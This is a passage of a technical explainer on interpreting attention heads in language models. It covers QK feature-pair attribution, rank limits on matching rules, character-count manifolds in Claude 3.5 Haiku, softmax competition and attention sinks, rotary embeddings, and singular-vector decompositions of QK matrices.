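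Changing "No" to "Yes" through the concordance heads took stronger steering than changing "Yes" to "No" through the discordance heads. The researchers suggest that several concordance heads may each check a different aspect of a statement, while a single mismatch can be enough to reject it. For example, a person can reject 24 × 4 = 1,023,331 without multiplying, because the number is far too large. Alternatively, the two groups of heads might simply differ in how strongly they normally affect the output.

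For the sum, Haiku seems to detect that 18 and 23 are five apart and check whether the number being added is 5. The researchers again found no clear sign that it calculates the answer first. Their evidence here comes from attention patterns and feature pairs, while the steering experiments they describe were on the banana prompt. Not finding a calculated answer is also weaker evidence than finding one would have been, because the answer could be hidden in the error terms or spread over features with other labels.

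*The Validation Gap* (2025) gives some independent support for the idea that models check answers separately from calculating them. It identifies "consistency heads" in four small open models. These heads attend strongly when the digits of a calculation's result match, or fail to match, the digits of the final answer. The models had trouble detecting an error that appeared in both the result and the final answer, which makes sense if the heads check only whether the two numbers agree. Altering the activations of a few of these heads improved detection. The comparison in Haiku appears more abstract, since it involves the interval between numbers and not just their digits.

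One further piece of evidence from Kamath and colleagues doesn't depend on a feature dictionary. It comes from the eigenvalues of $W_{QK}$. If $v$ is a direction that the matrix only stretches or reverses, so that $W_{QK}v = \lambda v$, then a query and a key that both consist of $v$ have the score (before scaling)

$$v^\top W_{QK}\, v = \lambda \lVert v \rVert^2$$

A positive eigenvalue $\lambda$ therefore raises the score when the two positions share this direction, and a negative one lowers it. The eigenvalues were mostly positive in the concordance heads and mostly negative in the discordance heads, as expected if the first group attends to matches and the second to mismatches. This suggests that the heads compare more than colours and sums, but the researchers have not established which other properties they can compare. They also don't know exactly what information the OV circuits use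 to produce the verdict.

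## Why does one score depend on so many features at once?

The explanations of Claude 3.5 Haiku's attention each named a few feature pairs, such as "yellow" with "banana", but these were only the largest terms in a much longer sum. If 100 features are active at the query position and 100 at the key position, the attention score has 10,000 feature-with-feature terms, plus 200 that pair a feature with a bias. Describing the head by its weights instead of by features doesn't avoid this. *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (2026) splits $W_Q$ and $W_K$ into simple parts, but the score is still a sum over pairs of parts.

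Most of the terms may be tiny. *Interactions Between Crosscoder Features* (2026) computed the interactions for an attention head, scaling each feature by its average strength when active. The interactions were quite sparse, and one pair was much stronger than any other. But small terms can still matter together. If 10,000 terms each have a size of 0.01 and random signs, their sum will typically have a size of about 1, which is enough to change one token's attention weight relative to another's by a factor of 2.7.

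Adding up all the terms that involve each feature shortens the list to 200 totals. Luger and colleagues used such totals to choose the features for a circuit diagram. But the totals don't show which query features go with which key features. A query feature that contributes 3 with one key feature and −3 with another has a total of 0, although it would strongly affect the score on a text where only one of those key features was active.

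### Matches that add up

Kamath and colleagues extended their "Aunt Sally" prompt to one about an "Aunt Mary Sue". It ends with "Aunt Mary", and Haiku continues with "Sue". Two matches contributed to the attention. "Mary" features on the query side interacted with "token after 'Mary'" features on the key side, and "name of aunt or uncle" features interacted with each other. The cross terms, such as "Mary" with "name of aunt or uncle", were weak.

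It follows that this part of the QK circuit has a rank of at least 2. A rank-1 circuit compares one query direction with one key direction, so every contribution is a product $a_i b_j$ of a number for the query feature and a number for the key feature. For any two query features and two key features,

$$(a_1 b_1)(a_2 b_2) = (a_1 b_2)(a_2 b_1)$$

If the two matches contributed 3 and 2, the two cross terms would have to multiply to 6, so they couldn't both be weak.

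Adding matches together is useful to the model. Suppose a text mentions Aunt Mary Sue, Aunt Sally and a Mary Jones, and that matching "Mary" adds 3 to a name's score and matching "aunt" adds 2. "Sue" then scores 5, "Jones" 3 and "Sally" 2, so the softmax gives "Sue" about 84% of the attention among the three. Neither match alone explains this, because Jones is also a Mary and Sally is also an aunt.

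Kamath and colleagues call even this account "a dramatic oversimplification". They saw several other kinds of interaction in the same heads, including one between the query-side bias and features for names in general.

### How much rank a matching rule needs

Many heads seem to apply a rule that matches each query with a particular kind of key. Anthropic's research notes show the induction rule as a roughly diagonal table of features. The table pairs X on the query side with "preceded by X" on the key side, and "preceded by Y" with "Y was two tokens back". Other combinations contribute little to the score.

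A table with $n$ non-zero entries on the diagonal and zeros everywhere else has rank $n$. An exact matching rule for 1,000 words would therefore need rank 1,000, far more than a head with $d_{\text{head}}$ of 64 or 128 can have. But an approximate table is enough, because the right partner only has to score higher than the others.

Rank 1 is still not enough, because a rank-1 circuit can pick out the right partner for at most two items. The score is $a_i b_j$, so the key with the largest $b_j$ scores highest if $a_i$ is positive, and the key with the smallest $b_j$ scores highest if $a_i$ is negative. If all the keys are present, only those two can score highest, whatever the query.

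With rank 2, there is no such limit. Place $n$ items at equal distances around a circle, and give the query and key for each item the same angle $\theta_i$. The score is then

$$s(i,j) = R\cos(\theta_i - \theta_j)$$

where $R$ depends on the lengths of the vectors. The score is highest when $i = j$, so every item finds its partner. The margin over the nearest competitor is $R\,(1 - \cos(2\pi/n))$, which is roughly $2\pi^2 R/n^2$ for large $n$. Doubling the number of items cuts it to about a quarter.

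| Items on the circle | Margin when $R = 1$ | $R$ needed for a margin of 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1 | 1 |
| 10 | 0.19 | about 5 |
| 100 | 0.0020 | about 500 |
| 1,000 | 0.000020 | about 50,000 |

With 1,000 words on one circle, a tiny error in a query would give a neighbouring word the highest score. Higher rank lets the items sit farther apart. *A Capacity-Based Rationale for Multi-Head Attention* (Adler, 2025) describes a construction in which each item's key is a random list of +1s and −1s, and each query is a copy of its partner's key. If the lists have 64 entries, the right partner scores 64, while the others typically score within about 8 of zero. The required list length grows only with the logarithm of the number of items.

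This construction assumes that every item has a direction in the residual stream perpendicular to all the others. If there are more items than dimensions, their directions overlap and the matches interfere with each other. Adler proved that the total key dimension of a layer's heads must then grow in proportion to the number of matches divided by the size of the residual stream, apart from logarithmic factors. In experiments on single layers, performance rose sharply at about the predicted capacity.

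A head can therefore match many more items than its rank, but the result may be harder to interpret. In Adler's construction, none of the 64 products in the score corresponds to a particular item. For a typical wrong pair, about half of the products raise the score and half lower it, and only the total is meaningful. The construction shows that a low-rank head could work this way, but it doesn't show that trained heads do.

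The rule "attend to whatever is most similar to the current token" requires far more rank if it has to work for any vector and not just for a fixed list of items. The most direct version scores each token by its dot product with the current one, and *Customizing the Inductive Biases of Softmax Attention using Structured Matrices* (2025) points out that a low-rank matrix can't represent this. *On the Benefits of Rank in Attention Layers* (2024) proves that one full-rank head can find the nearest neighbour of a vector, but a layer of low-rank heads needs a very large number of heads unless their rank is close to the dimension of the vectors. *Low-Rank Bottleneck in Multi-head Attention Models* (Bhojanapalli, Yun and colleagues, 2020) had already argued that small heads limit what attention can express. Since $d_{\text{head}}$ is much smaller than the residual stream's dimension in most language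 models, a head can compare tokens in only some respects.

Researchers can estimate from the weights how much of its available rank a head uses. Raza, Bilal and colleagues (2026), in *Attend at the Right Resolution*, do this to make attention faster on long texts. They split $W_{QK}$ into pairs of query and key directions with strengths $\sigma_i$, known as singular values, and compute

$$p_i = \frac{\sigma_i^2}{\sum_j \sigma_j^2}, \qquad r = \exp\Big(-\sum_i p_i \log p_i\Big)$$

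The effective rank $r$ is 4 if four directions are equally strong and the rest have no strength, and close to 1 if one direction dominates. Their method varies the number of directions it keeps for each head and uses them to choose which stretches of text the head should read. When the model attends to the whole text, 88.1% of its attention falls on those stretches, so a reduced version of the QK circuit can often find the tokens that matter.

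A head's effective rank doesn't show how many rules the head follows, because three unrelated rank-1 rules can together have the same singular values as a single rank-3 rule. Lee and colleagues address a narrower question. They look for the low-rank part of a QK circuit that handles a particular property, such as a word's category.

### One quantity, many features

Sometimes several features represent different values of the same quantity. *When Models Manipulate Manifolds* (Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues, 2026) studied how Claude 3.5 Haiku decides where to break lines in fixed-width text. The model receives tokens without character counts, so it has to work out the width from earlier lines, count the characters in the current line, and judge whether the next word will fit.

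The researchers found ten features that represent the number of characters so far in the line. One was active from about 35 to 55 characters, and another from about 45 to 65. At most counts, two features were active at once. When the researchers averaged the model's activations for each count from 1 to 150, the averages formed a curve, and six dimensions captured 95% of the variation among them. The ten features therefore mark positions along a single curve. A similar set of features on the line-break tokens represents the width of the line.

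Certain heads, called boundary heads, compare the current character count with the length of the previous line. They attend back to the previous line break when the current line is almost full. In the QK attribution for one prompt, the top query feature was "the current character count is 35–50" and the top key feature was "the previous line was 40–60 characters long". That pair is correct for this prompt, but a text with longer lines would have a different top pair. If each quantity has ten features, the weights contain 100 interactions for this one comparison, though only about four pairs are active at a time.

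The curves allow a much shorter description. The boundary head's QK circuit rotates one curve relative to the other, so that each character count lines up with a slightly larger line width. On a simple circle, the score would be

$$s = R\cos(\theta_{\text{width}} - \theta_{\text{count}} - \delta)$$

which is highest when the width exceeds the count by a fixed offset $\delta$. The researchers checked this with directions they had trained to detect each count and each width. In the residual stream, the cosine similarity between count and width directions was never more than about 0.25. After the boundary head's query and key matrices, it was close to 1 for widths slightly larger than the count. A random head in the same layer showed almost no such structure.

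A single dimension would not work here, for the same reason that a rank-1 circuit can't match more than two items. The score would be the product of the count and the width, so it would keep rising as either one grew instead of peaking near the end of the line. Dimensions beyond the second make the peak sharper. With 100 positions on a circle and vector length held fixed, adding waves that go round two and three times as fast increases the margin from 0.0020 to 0.0092 but raises the rank from 2 to 6. Gurnee and colleagues found that such waves describe the model's counting curve nearly as well as any description with the same number of dimensions.

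Even so, one boundary head isn't enough to determine how many characters remain in the line. The head the researchers examined most closely gives similar outputs for 5 and 17. The model uses sets of about three heads with different offsets, and their combined output distinguishes the two cases. On real text, the heads' attention peaked at different distances from the end of the line, as the researchers had predicted from the weights.

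They also tested the counting curve by intervening in the model. When they replaced the part of the activations in the six-dimensional subspace with the average for a different count, the model broke the line in a different place. Removing the subspace had a large effect only where the next token was a line break. These experiments show that the model uses the curve, while the evidence for the rotation comes from the trained directions and the attention patterns.

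The description doesn't cover everything that affects these scores. Some heads that help with the counting normally attend from one line break to the previous one. When the researchers inserted "@@", which marks positions in records of code changes, these heads also attended to it, and the model became less likely to break the line where it should. Most of the 180 two-character strings they tried had only a moderate effect.

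Gurnee and colleagues use the term "complexity tax" for the extra difficulty of a description made of many separate features. But they needed the features to find the curve. They first tried to study the task without them and made little progress, partly because they didn't know that the model represents the character count and the line width separately. The curve was also easy to work with because researchers can calculate the true count for any text. Doing the same for a property such as how relevant a passage is to a question would be much harder.

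### Training for fewer pairs

If most of the sum doesn't matter, a trained dictionary should be able to leave most of it out. Wynroe and Sharkey (2024), in *Decomposing the QK Circuit with Bilinear Sparse Dictionary Learning*, tried this on three layers of GPT-2 Small. For each layer, they trained one transcoder to produce the queries of all 12 heads and another to produce the keys. They mainly aimed to reproduce the attention patterns rather than the exact queries and keys, because many differences between queries or keys only affect scores that are too low to matter after the softmax. Each transcoder had 2,400 features. When they tried to reproduce the queries and keys themselves, they needed about 16,000 features to get similarly accurate patterns.

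The interactions between 2,400 query features and 2,400 key features in 12 heads make a table of about 69 million entries. Wynroe and Sharkey then trained a mask, which multiplies each entry by a learned number, with a penalty that pushed most of these numbers to zero. Between 25,000 and 51,000 entries remained, less than 0.1% of the table. The attention patterns were still accurate, and the model kept almost all of its performance when it used reconstructed patterns. That is a fairly weak test, though, because the model also performed reasonably well without the correct patterns.

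The 0.1% figure makes the result look sparser than it is. Between 80 and 95% of the features had stopped activating, so removing their interactions had no effect. Among the remaining features, the mask removed 80 to 90% of the interactions. On average, 14 to 20 features were active on each side. Twenty features on each side make 400 pairs, so a single score might still depend on 40 to 80 of them, if the mask is as likely to keep pairs that occur together as other pairs.

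Some of the surviving pairs made sense. In layer 10, a query feature for months interacted with a key feature for numbers that might be days of the month. In a name mover head, which attends to names and copies them, two query features interacted with the same "name" feature on the key side. One was for prepositions and conjunctions, and the other was for titles. Many other features and pairs were hard to interpret.

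In April 2025, Jermyn, Lindsey and colleagues, in *Progress on Attention*, reported a stricter approach called QK diagonalization. Each query feature has exactly one partner on the key side, and all other combinations are left out of the sum. With $u_i$ for the strength of the $i$-th query feature and $v_i$ for the strength of its partner, the score becomes

$$s(q,k) = \sum_i u_i(q)\, v_i(k)$$

In this basic version, each pair has rank 1. If it worked, 20 active pairs would give a sum of 20 terms instead of 400.

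The researchers struggled to reduce the normalised error in the attention pattern to about 0.25 while keeping L0, the number of active pairs, well below $d_{\text{head}}$. Even an error of 0.25 is large, since it leaves roughly a quarter of the variation in the pattern unexplained. A head already computes its score as a sum of $d_{\text{head}}$ products, one for each entry of the query and key, so an explanation with that many active pairs is no shorter than the original calculation.

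In almost every version the researchers tried, about 1,000 induction features accounted for nearly all of the attention score. These features were usually easy to interpret, and many did more than match identical tokens. Some handled surnames, others directions such as north, and others syllables in words that start with C or K. The remaining features were mostly inactive when the researchers trained on a single head. When they trained on several heads at once, about half of the remaining features raised the scores and half lowered them, so their effects cancelled out.

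### A training problem or a high rank?

Jermyn and colleagues suspected that attention patterns can't be reproduced with a reasonable number of rank-1 pairs, though they also considered that their training setup might have been poor. Adding features to an autoencoder normally reduces its error at a given L0, but in almost every version of their setup, it made no difference.

This doesn't rule out a training problem. Inactive features are a common sign of one, and Wynroe and Sharkey thought their own transcoders, which had many, were probably not trained as well as they could have been. They also suggested that the features may be inactive because QK circuits use only a small share of the features in the residual stream.

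The two studies suggest that an attention pattern may depend on few features but many pairs of them. Wynroe and Sharkey got accurate patterns from 14 to 20 active features on each side, but they let any query feature interact with any key feature. Jermyn and colleagues allowed each feature only one partner. That works for induction, where X pairs with "preceded by X", but not for a head in which prepositions and titles both attend to names. The "name" feature would need a separate copy for each partner, or the query features would have to merge into one that is harder to label. The comparison is only suggestive, because the studies used different models and measured error differently.

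The 1,000 induction features also suggest that rank is part of the problem. An induction head applies one general rule to many words, and rank-1 pairs can represent that rule only in pieces, much as ten features represented one character count. Jermyn and colleagues therefore turned to higher-rank features, in which each side of a pair is a short vector and the dot product of the two vectors is added to the score. A single feature of this kind could represent a whole matching rule.

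Luger and colleagues still listed high rank as an unsolved problem in May 2026. They doubt that a sum of rank-1 heads can approximate every real head, so they expect some attention units, the single-purpose parts into which a layer might divide, to have a higher rank. Most might have a rank between 2 and 6, which they consider manageable because researchers have already interpreted features of about that size. The six-dimensional counting curve is at the top of this range. Other units might need a rank close to $d_{\text{head}}$, which would be hard even to visualise.

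The researchers suggest Haiku's answer-selection head as a possible high-rank unit. It seems to look for relevant content in general but uses different features for multiple-choice questions, sentiment labels and dialogue. The head's key matrix maps some of these features close together even though they are nearly perpendicular in the residual stream, so the head may treat them as more alike than their labels suggest. The researchers don't yet have a description of the head precise enough to test on every example.

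Methods that divide a layer into new units don't remove this difficulty. Low-Rank Sparse Attention, for example, gives its units a simple rule for what to copy but still uses full-size QK circuits to decide where to attend. If some units have a rank near $d_{\text{head}}$, the list of feature pairs will be long even for the right unit, and researchers will need descriptions that cover many pairs at once, as the counting curve does.

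## Why does explaining a score not explain where the head attends?

A head attends to a position when that position's score is higher than the others, but the feature pairs behind one score don't explain the other scores. Suppose three positions have scores of 4.5, 4.0 and 1.0. The softmax gives them attention weights of about 0.61, 0.37 and 0.02. If the second score rises to 6.5, the head attends mostly to the second position and the first position's weight falls to about 0.12, even though the same feature pairs still give the first position a score of 4.5.

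Only the differences between scores matter. For any two positions, the ratio of the weights is

$$\frac{A_{q,1}}{A_{q,2}} = e^{s(q,1) - s(q,2)}$$

so adding 10 to every score changes no weight at all. Part of any score is therefore irrelevant to where the head attends, and it can be the largest part.

### When the top feature pair favours a rival

In the earlier worked example, the score of 4.5 came mostly from features Q1 and K1. Suppose K1 is also active at the two other positions, with strengths of 4 and 1, and K2 is inactive at both.

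| | First position | Second position | Third position |
|---|---|---|---|
| Q1 with K1 | 3 | 4 | 1 |
| Q2 with K2 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Bias with K2 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 |
| **Score** | **4.5** | **4.0** | **1.0** |
| **Weight** | **0.61** | **0.37** | **0.02** |

A QK attribution for the first position would rank the pair Q1 and K1 first. But that pair adds even more to the second position's score. Without Q1, the scores would be 1.5, 0 and 0, and the first position's weight would rise to 0.69. The first position gets the most attention because of K2, which accounts for only a third of its score.

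QK attribution can produce such a list for every position, including the negative terms, so the necessary information is available. But Kamath and colleagues acknowledge that they have no automatic way to pick out the inhibitory effects that matter. A person has to look for them, and in a 1,000-token text, explaining why the head attends from the last token to one position means checking the 999 other positions it could have attended to.

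Luger and colleagues describe a head in Claude 3.5 Haiku that seems to attend to a token mostly because the competing tokens score low. They generated 185 sentences that each listed five cities as being in one country, although one of the cities was foreign. In 98% of cases, the head attended from the country's name more to the foreign city than to any other city. They then compared the head's queries for countries with its keys for cities, after subtracting the average query and the average key. The cosine similarity between a country's query and the keys of its own cities averaged −0.47, while for cities elsewhere it was close to zero.

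The foreign city therefore has an unremarkable score, and it gets the most attention because the head suppresses the others. Splitting only the foreign city's score into feature pairs could miss this suppression. The head also raises some scores, as in one ordinary text about Zambia where the top feature pair, which combined "Ivory Coast" with "Zambian", increased the score.

Competition also lets a head follow a rule such as "attend to A if present, otherwise B". The head only has to give A a higher score than B. Suppose A scores 8, B scores 4 and ten other tokens score 0. Without A in the text, B gets about 85% of the attention. With A, B gets less than 2%, although its score and feature pairs are the same in both texts. Luger and colleagues don't know how often heads work this way, because they have studied only one query-key pair at a time.

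### Comparing a score with the average

Franco and Crovella (2025), in *Pinpointing Attention-Causal Communication in Language Models*, introduced a measure called relative attention, which builds the rivals into the quantity to be explained. It is a position's score minus the average score of the others. With $m$ positions and $s_j$ for the score of position $j$,

$$\tilde{s}_j = s_j - \frac{1}{m-1}\sum_{i \neq j} s_i$$

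In the example, the first position's relative attention is 4.5 − 2.5 = 2. Anything that adds the same amount to every score cancels out.

Relative attention is linear in the scores, so it can still be divided exactly into contributions. As Franco, Loughridge and Crovella (2026), in *Singular Vectors of Attention Heads Align with Features*, point out, one only has to replace the vector at the key position with its difference from the average of the others:

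$$\tilde{s}_j = x_q^\top M \Big( x_j - \frac{1}{m-1}\sum_{i \neq j} x_i \Big)$$

where $M$ is again the scaled QK matrix. The pair Q1 and K1 now contributes 3 − 2.5 = 0.5, while the other two terms still contribute 1 and 0.5. A pair that made up two thirds of the score makes up only a quarter of the relative attention.

A position that gets more than an equal share of the attention, $1/m$, always has positive relative attention. A weight above $1/m$ means that $e^{s_j}$ is larger than the average of all the exponentials. That average is never smaller than the exponential of the average score, so $s_j$ must be above average. But a position can have positive relative attention and get less than an equal share. When the second score in the example rises to 6.5, the first position still has a relative attention of 0.75, even though its weight of 0.12 is well below a third.

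The weakness of a plain average is that it counts every competing token equally. Suppose one token in a text of 1,000 scores 5 and the rest score 0, which gives it 13% of the attention. If another token's score rises to 8, the original token's share falls to less than 4%, but its relative attention falls by only 0.008.

The softmax gives the strongest rivals the most influence. If a feature pair adds $c_i$ to the score at each position $i$, then strengthening the pair slightly changes the weight $A_j$ in proportion to

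$$A_j \Big( c_j - \sum_i A_i c_i \Big)$$

This compares the pair's contribution at position $j$ with its attention-weighted average contribution. For Q1 and K1 at the first position, the difference in brackets is 3 − 3.33 = −0.33. The pair reduces attention to that position, as removing Q1 showed, but relative attention gives it a score of +0.5. The two measures agree, up to a constant factor, only when all the weights are equal and the head therefore doesn't favor any position.

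The formula is exact only for very small changes, so Franco, Rohr and colleagues (2026), in *Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models*, add up its values while all the scores grow from zero to their actual size. They made this change to a tracing method built on relative attention, which they found had included spurious components. However, finding the contributions to a weight now requires a calculation over the whole row of scores instead of one simple subtraction.

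### Attention with nowhere to go

A head's attention weights must sum to 1 even if no token is relevant to the head. Many heads then attend to the first token, which is usually a beginning-of-text marker (BOS) with no meaning of its own. Researchers call such a token an attention sink.

Sinks take up a large share of all attention. *Do New Attention Mechanisms Actually Fix Attention Sinks at Million-Token Context?* (2026) cites Qiu and colleagues, who found that the first token received 46.7% of the attention on average, and 83% in one layer, in a model with 15 billion parameters. *Why do LLMs attend to the first token?* (Barbero, Arroyo and colleagues, 2025) reports that the first token received almost 80% of the attention for a typical prompt in Llama 3.1 405B.

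They also examined a head in the first layer of Google's Gemma 7B that attends to the previous token if it is an apostrophe, and otherwise to the BOS token. This is a real case of "attend to A if present, otherwise B". Of the value vectors they plotted, the apostrophe's was the longest and the BOS token's was the shortest, so the head adds very little to the residual stream when it attends to BOS.

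Barbero and colleagues argue that models need this option because repeated attention would otherwise blend the tokens' representations. When they changed one word in a prompt, such as "greatest" to "best", the change spread much further through Gemma 7B without the BOS token. This supports their account, although removing a token the model normally relies on may disrupt it in other ways.

The sink is often the most important competing position. If we add a sink with a score of 7 to the three positions in the example, it gets 88% of the attention and the first position gets 7%. If some query feature lowers the sink's score to 2, the first position gets 58%. The head then attends to the first position because of a feature pair at the sink, which the attribution for the first position's score doesn't include.

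A feature pair that raises every score except the sink's also matters. It doesn't favour any of the other tokens, but it helps determine whether the head reads from them at all. In a poster on their method, *Why do attention heads attend where they do?*, Franco and Crovella report "control signals" that produce sinks, with examples on the key side in GPT-2 and on the query side in Gemma-2 2B.

Attention plots are easy to misread for the same reason. A head that puts 90% of its weight on the first token probably isn't selecting that token for its content, and what the head does may be visible only in the remaining 10%. *Retrofitting Unbounded Context onto Stock Language Models* (2026) therefore excludes sinks, which held 60% of the raw attention, when it classifies heads by where they attend. Spreading a head's sink attention evenly over the 64 most recent tokens did more damage than switching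 the head off, which is good evidence that the head was not reading information from the sink.

But its definition of a sink is broad, covering all line breaks and any token that receives more than 5% of the attention in the window. The boundary heads that Gurnee and colleagues studied attend to line breaks to get the width of the previous line, so this rule would discard the attention that explains them.

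Researchers also disagree about whether sinks carry information. Ruscio, Nanni and Silvestri (2026), in *Where does Absolute Position come from in decoder-only Transformers?*, tried to read the topic of a text from the residual stream at the strongest sinks and did no better than chance. When they moved the BOS token to a later position in Llama and Mistral models, the sink moved with it. Yet in Qwen-2.5-3B, which has no BOS token, some heads that attend to the first token pass on information about which token it is. *BOS Summary* (2026) cites work on models that process both images and text in which the sink carries global information that affects the output. It is reasonable to assume by default that a head attending to a sink is inactive, but one has to check what the head copies from the sink.

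A different softmax could remove the need for a sink. *Garbage Attention in Large Language Models* (2026) describes a proposal by Miller to add a constant to the denominator. With a constant of 1, the weight becomes

$$A_{q,k} = \frac{e^{s(q,k)}}{1 + \sum_j e^{s(q,j)}}$$

and all the weights can be close to zero at once. In such a model, adding the same amount to every score would no longer be irrelevant, because it would change how much the head reads in total.

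### The same features at different distances

Up to this point, two features have had one fixed interaction in a given head. In many current models, the interaction depends on how far apart the tokens are, because these models use rotary position embeddings (RoPE). RoPE divides the query and the key into pairs of numbers, treats each pair as a point in a plane, and rotates it by an angle proportional to the token's position. The score then depends on the positions only through their difference:

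$$s(q,k) = \frac{x_q^\top W_Q^\top R^{\,k-q}\, W_K\, x_k}{\sqrt{d_{\text{head}}}}$$

Here $R$ is a matrix of separate rotations, one for each plane:

$$\begin{pmatrix} \cos g & -\sin g \\ \sin g & \cos g \end{pmatrix}$$

The angle $g$ ranges from 1 radian per token in the fastest plane to about 1/10,000 in the slowest, although some models use slower rotations. The head has a different QK matrix, $W_Q^\top R^{\,k-q} W_K$, for every distance.

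If two features interact in only one plane, their contribution at a distance of $\Delta$ tokens is $r\cos(\varphi - g\Delta)$. Here $\varphi$ is the angle between them before the rotation, and $r$ is the largest contribution they can make. With $r = 3$ and $\varphi = 0$, the contributions are:

| Distance in tokens | Fastest plane ($g = 1$) | Slowest plane ($g = 1/10{,}000$) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.00 | 3.00 |
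| 1 | 1.62 | 3.00 |
| 3 | −2.97 | 3.00 |
| 100 | 2.59 | 3.00 |
| 10,000 | −2.86 | 1.62 |

In the fastest-rotating plane, the same two features raise the attention score at a distance of one token and lower it at a distance of three. Real features usually interact in many planes, and their contribution to the score is the sum of the waves from those planes.

Barbero, Vitvitskyi and colleagues (2024) showed in *Round and Round We Go! What makes Rotary Positional Encodings useful?* that RoPE need not weaken attention to distant tokens, although people often assume it does. Scores decline with distance if the query and key start out aligned, but for random queries and keys the expected score is zero at every distance. They also proved that for any query and any chosen distance, some key has its highest score at exactly that distance.

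Gemma 7B uses this property to attend by position. In the first layer, one head attends to the current token and another to the previous one, whatever the tokens are. Both rely on the fastest rotations. One can build a previous-token head by giving every token the same key and using that key, turned back by one step, as the query. Only the key one token back then lines up with the query. Barbero and colleagues found something very similar in the trained model. They also proved that a head without position embeddings can't do this, because it can't distinguish repeated tokens.

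Most of the length of Gemma's queries and keys is in the slow planes. Distance barely affects these planes, so the researchers believe they carry information about meaning. Length only limits how much a plane can contribute to the score, so the lengths are indirect evidence. The apostrophe head fits this account because it seems to use fast rotations to detect an apostrophe one token back and slow ones to attend to BOS from any distance.

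Even the slowest rotations misalign a query and key that are far enough apart. The researchers trained models with 2 billion parameters from scratch, leaving the slowest quarter of the planes unrotated, and prediction improved slightly on one dataset and hardly at all on another. The models' context windows held only about 8,000 tokens, too few for the slowest planes to turn far.

QK attribution still works with RoPE if you use the matrix for the actual distance between the tokens. The contributions add up to the score, but an interaction measured at one distance may not hold at another. A table of interactions computed from the weights, like the one Liu and Deng made for Gemma-2-9B, would need a separate version for each distance. Franco, Rohr and colleagues instead keep one matrix per head and apply the rotations to the token vectors. This simplifies the analysis, but each feature pair's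 contribution still depends on distance.

RoPE also changes which terms can be ignored. The bias-with-bias term, which otherwise has no effect on the attention weights, varies with distance under RoPE and could by itself make a head attend to the previous token. If a head's keys are nearly identical for all tokens, an autoencoder might well assign what they share to its bias, which would leave the most important term in the attribution without a feature label.

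Even when two tokens keep the same distance and score, the attention weight between them can depend on where they are in the text, because the softmax for a later query includes more tokens. A token that scores 4.5 gets 91% of the attention when nine other tokens score 0, but only 8% when 999 do. Ruscio and colleagues identify this growing number of tokens as one reason attention in RoPE models depends on absolute position. On texts of 256 tokens, the dependence was largely confined to queries among the first 25 tokens, which would be expected if most distant tokens score too low to add much to the softmax sum.

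## Can the relevant directions be found without a feature dictionary?

Most of the feature pairs described so far came from a trained dictionary, so any fault in the dictionary carries over to the explanation. Researchers have tried two methods that don't need a dictionary. One is to read directions from the head's weights, because the weights determine which directions the head can respond to. The other is to look at how queries and keys that share a property differ from those that don't.

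### Pairs of directions in the weights

A singular value decomposition (SVD) writes a matrix as a sum of paired directions. For a QK matrix, the sum has at most $d_{\text{head}}$ terms:

$$W_{QK} = \sum_i \sigma_i\, u_i v_i^\top$$

The query-side directions $u_i$ have length 1 and are perpendicular to each other, and so are the key-side directions $v_i$. Together they are called singular vectors. The singular value $\sigma_i$ is the strength of the pair. The attention score becomes

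$$s(q,k) = \frac{1}{\sqrt{d_{\text{head}}}} \sum_i \sigma_i\, (u_i^\top x_q)(v_i^\top x_k)$$

A head with a $d_{\text{head}}$ of 64 therefore has at most 64 terms per score, while a feature dictionary can easily produce 10,000. The terms sum exactly to the score, with no error term. Each query direction is paired with exactly one key direction, which is what Jermyn and colleagues tried to train with QK diagonalization.

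Multiplying the query and key vectors entry by entry also splits the score into 64 terms, as the SVD does, but the individual entries are arbitrary. Without rotary embeddings, rotating all the queries and keys together would change every product but no score. The SVD avoids this arbitrariness because it depends only on $W_{QK}$.

Franco and Crovella gave a reason to expect the singular vectors of a head's QK matrix to be meaningful in *Sparse Attention Decomposition Applied to Circuit Tracing* (2024), though the decomposition itself doesn't guarantee this. Suppose a head has to give a high score whenever the query contains a direction $x$ and the key contains a direction $y$. Of all rank-1 matrices with a given norm, the one that pairs $x$ with $y$ gives the highest score. Training should therefore push a pair of singular vectors towards $x$ and $y$, and a score that depends on this match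 should need only a few terms of the decomposition. For heads that don't test for particular directions, they expected most or all of the singular vectors to contribute.

Even if a head does match features, the SVD may not recover them. Suppose it has two matching rules of equal strength, $x_1$ with $y_1$ and $x_2$ with $y_2$, and the directions on each side are perpendicular. Then

$$x_1 y_1^\top + x_2 y_2^\top = \tfrac{1}{2}(x_1 + x_2)(y_1 + y_2)^\top + \tfrac{1}{2}(x_1 - x_2)(y_1 - y_2)^\top$$

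and both sides are valid decompositions. The weights can't settle whether the head looks for two features or for their sum and difference. If one rule is stronger, the ambiguity disappears.

Overlapping features are a more serious problem, because singular vectors have to be perpendicular and so can't all match features that aren't. In the same example, if $x_1$ and $x_2$ are 60 degrees apart, the query-side singular vectors point along their sum and difference. Their cosine similarities with $x_1$ are 0.87 and 0.5, so neither one is the feature.

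### When singular vectors match features

In *Singular Vectors of Attention Heads Align with Features*, Franco and colleagues studied a small model whose features they could observe directly. Each token is a sum of features with random strengths. The model has to recover those strengths from the token, and an attention head has to attend to tokens whose features match the query's in a specified way. Training adjusts both the feature directions and the head's weights.

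In a model with 20 features, 10 dimensions and no attention head, the features formed ten pairs, with the two features in each pair pointing in opposite directions. The researchers then added a head that had to attend whenever the query contained one particular feature and the key contained another. After training, the head had one large singular value, and its singular vectors matched the two features, which had also become perpendicular to all the others. In a larger model with 100 features, 20 pairs affected the head's attention, each to a different degree, and all 20 matched singular vectors.

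The pairs aligned one at a time, starting with the most important. In one run, the first query-side singular vector had turned towards its feature by about step 1,500, while the feature hardly moved. The second singular vector kept turning until about step 4,000, and then the second feature abruptly became more nearly perpendicular to the first. Alignment is much easier when features can shift like this. In a language model, many heads read the same residual stream, so the features can't be arranged to suit just one head.

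For a head with one feature pair to detect, Franco and colleagues proved what the singular vectors must be if the features stay fixed. Write $x_1$ and $y_1$ for the pair, and let $\Sigma_X = \sum_i x_i x_i^\top$ run over all the query-side features, with $\Sigma_Y$ defined in the same way for the key side. After training, $W_{QK}$ has rank 1, with

$$u_1 \propto \Sigma_X^{-1} x_1, \qquad v_1 \propto \Sigma_Y^{-1} y_1$$

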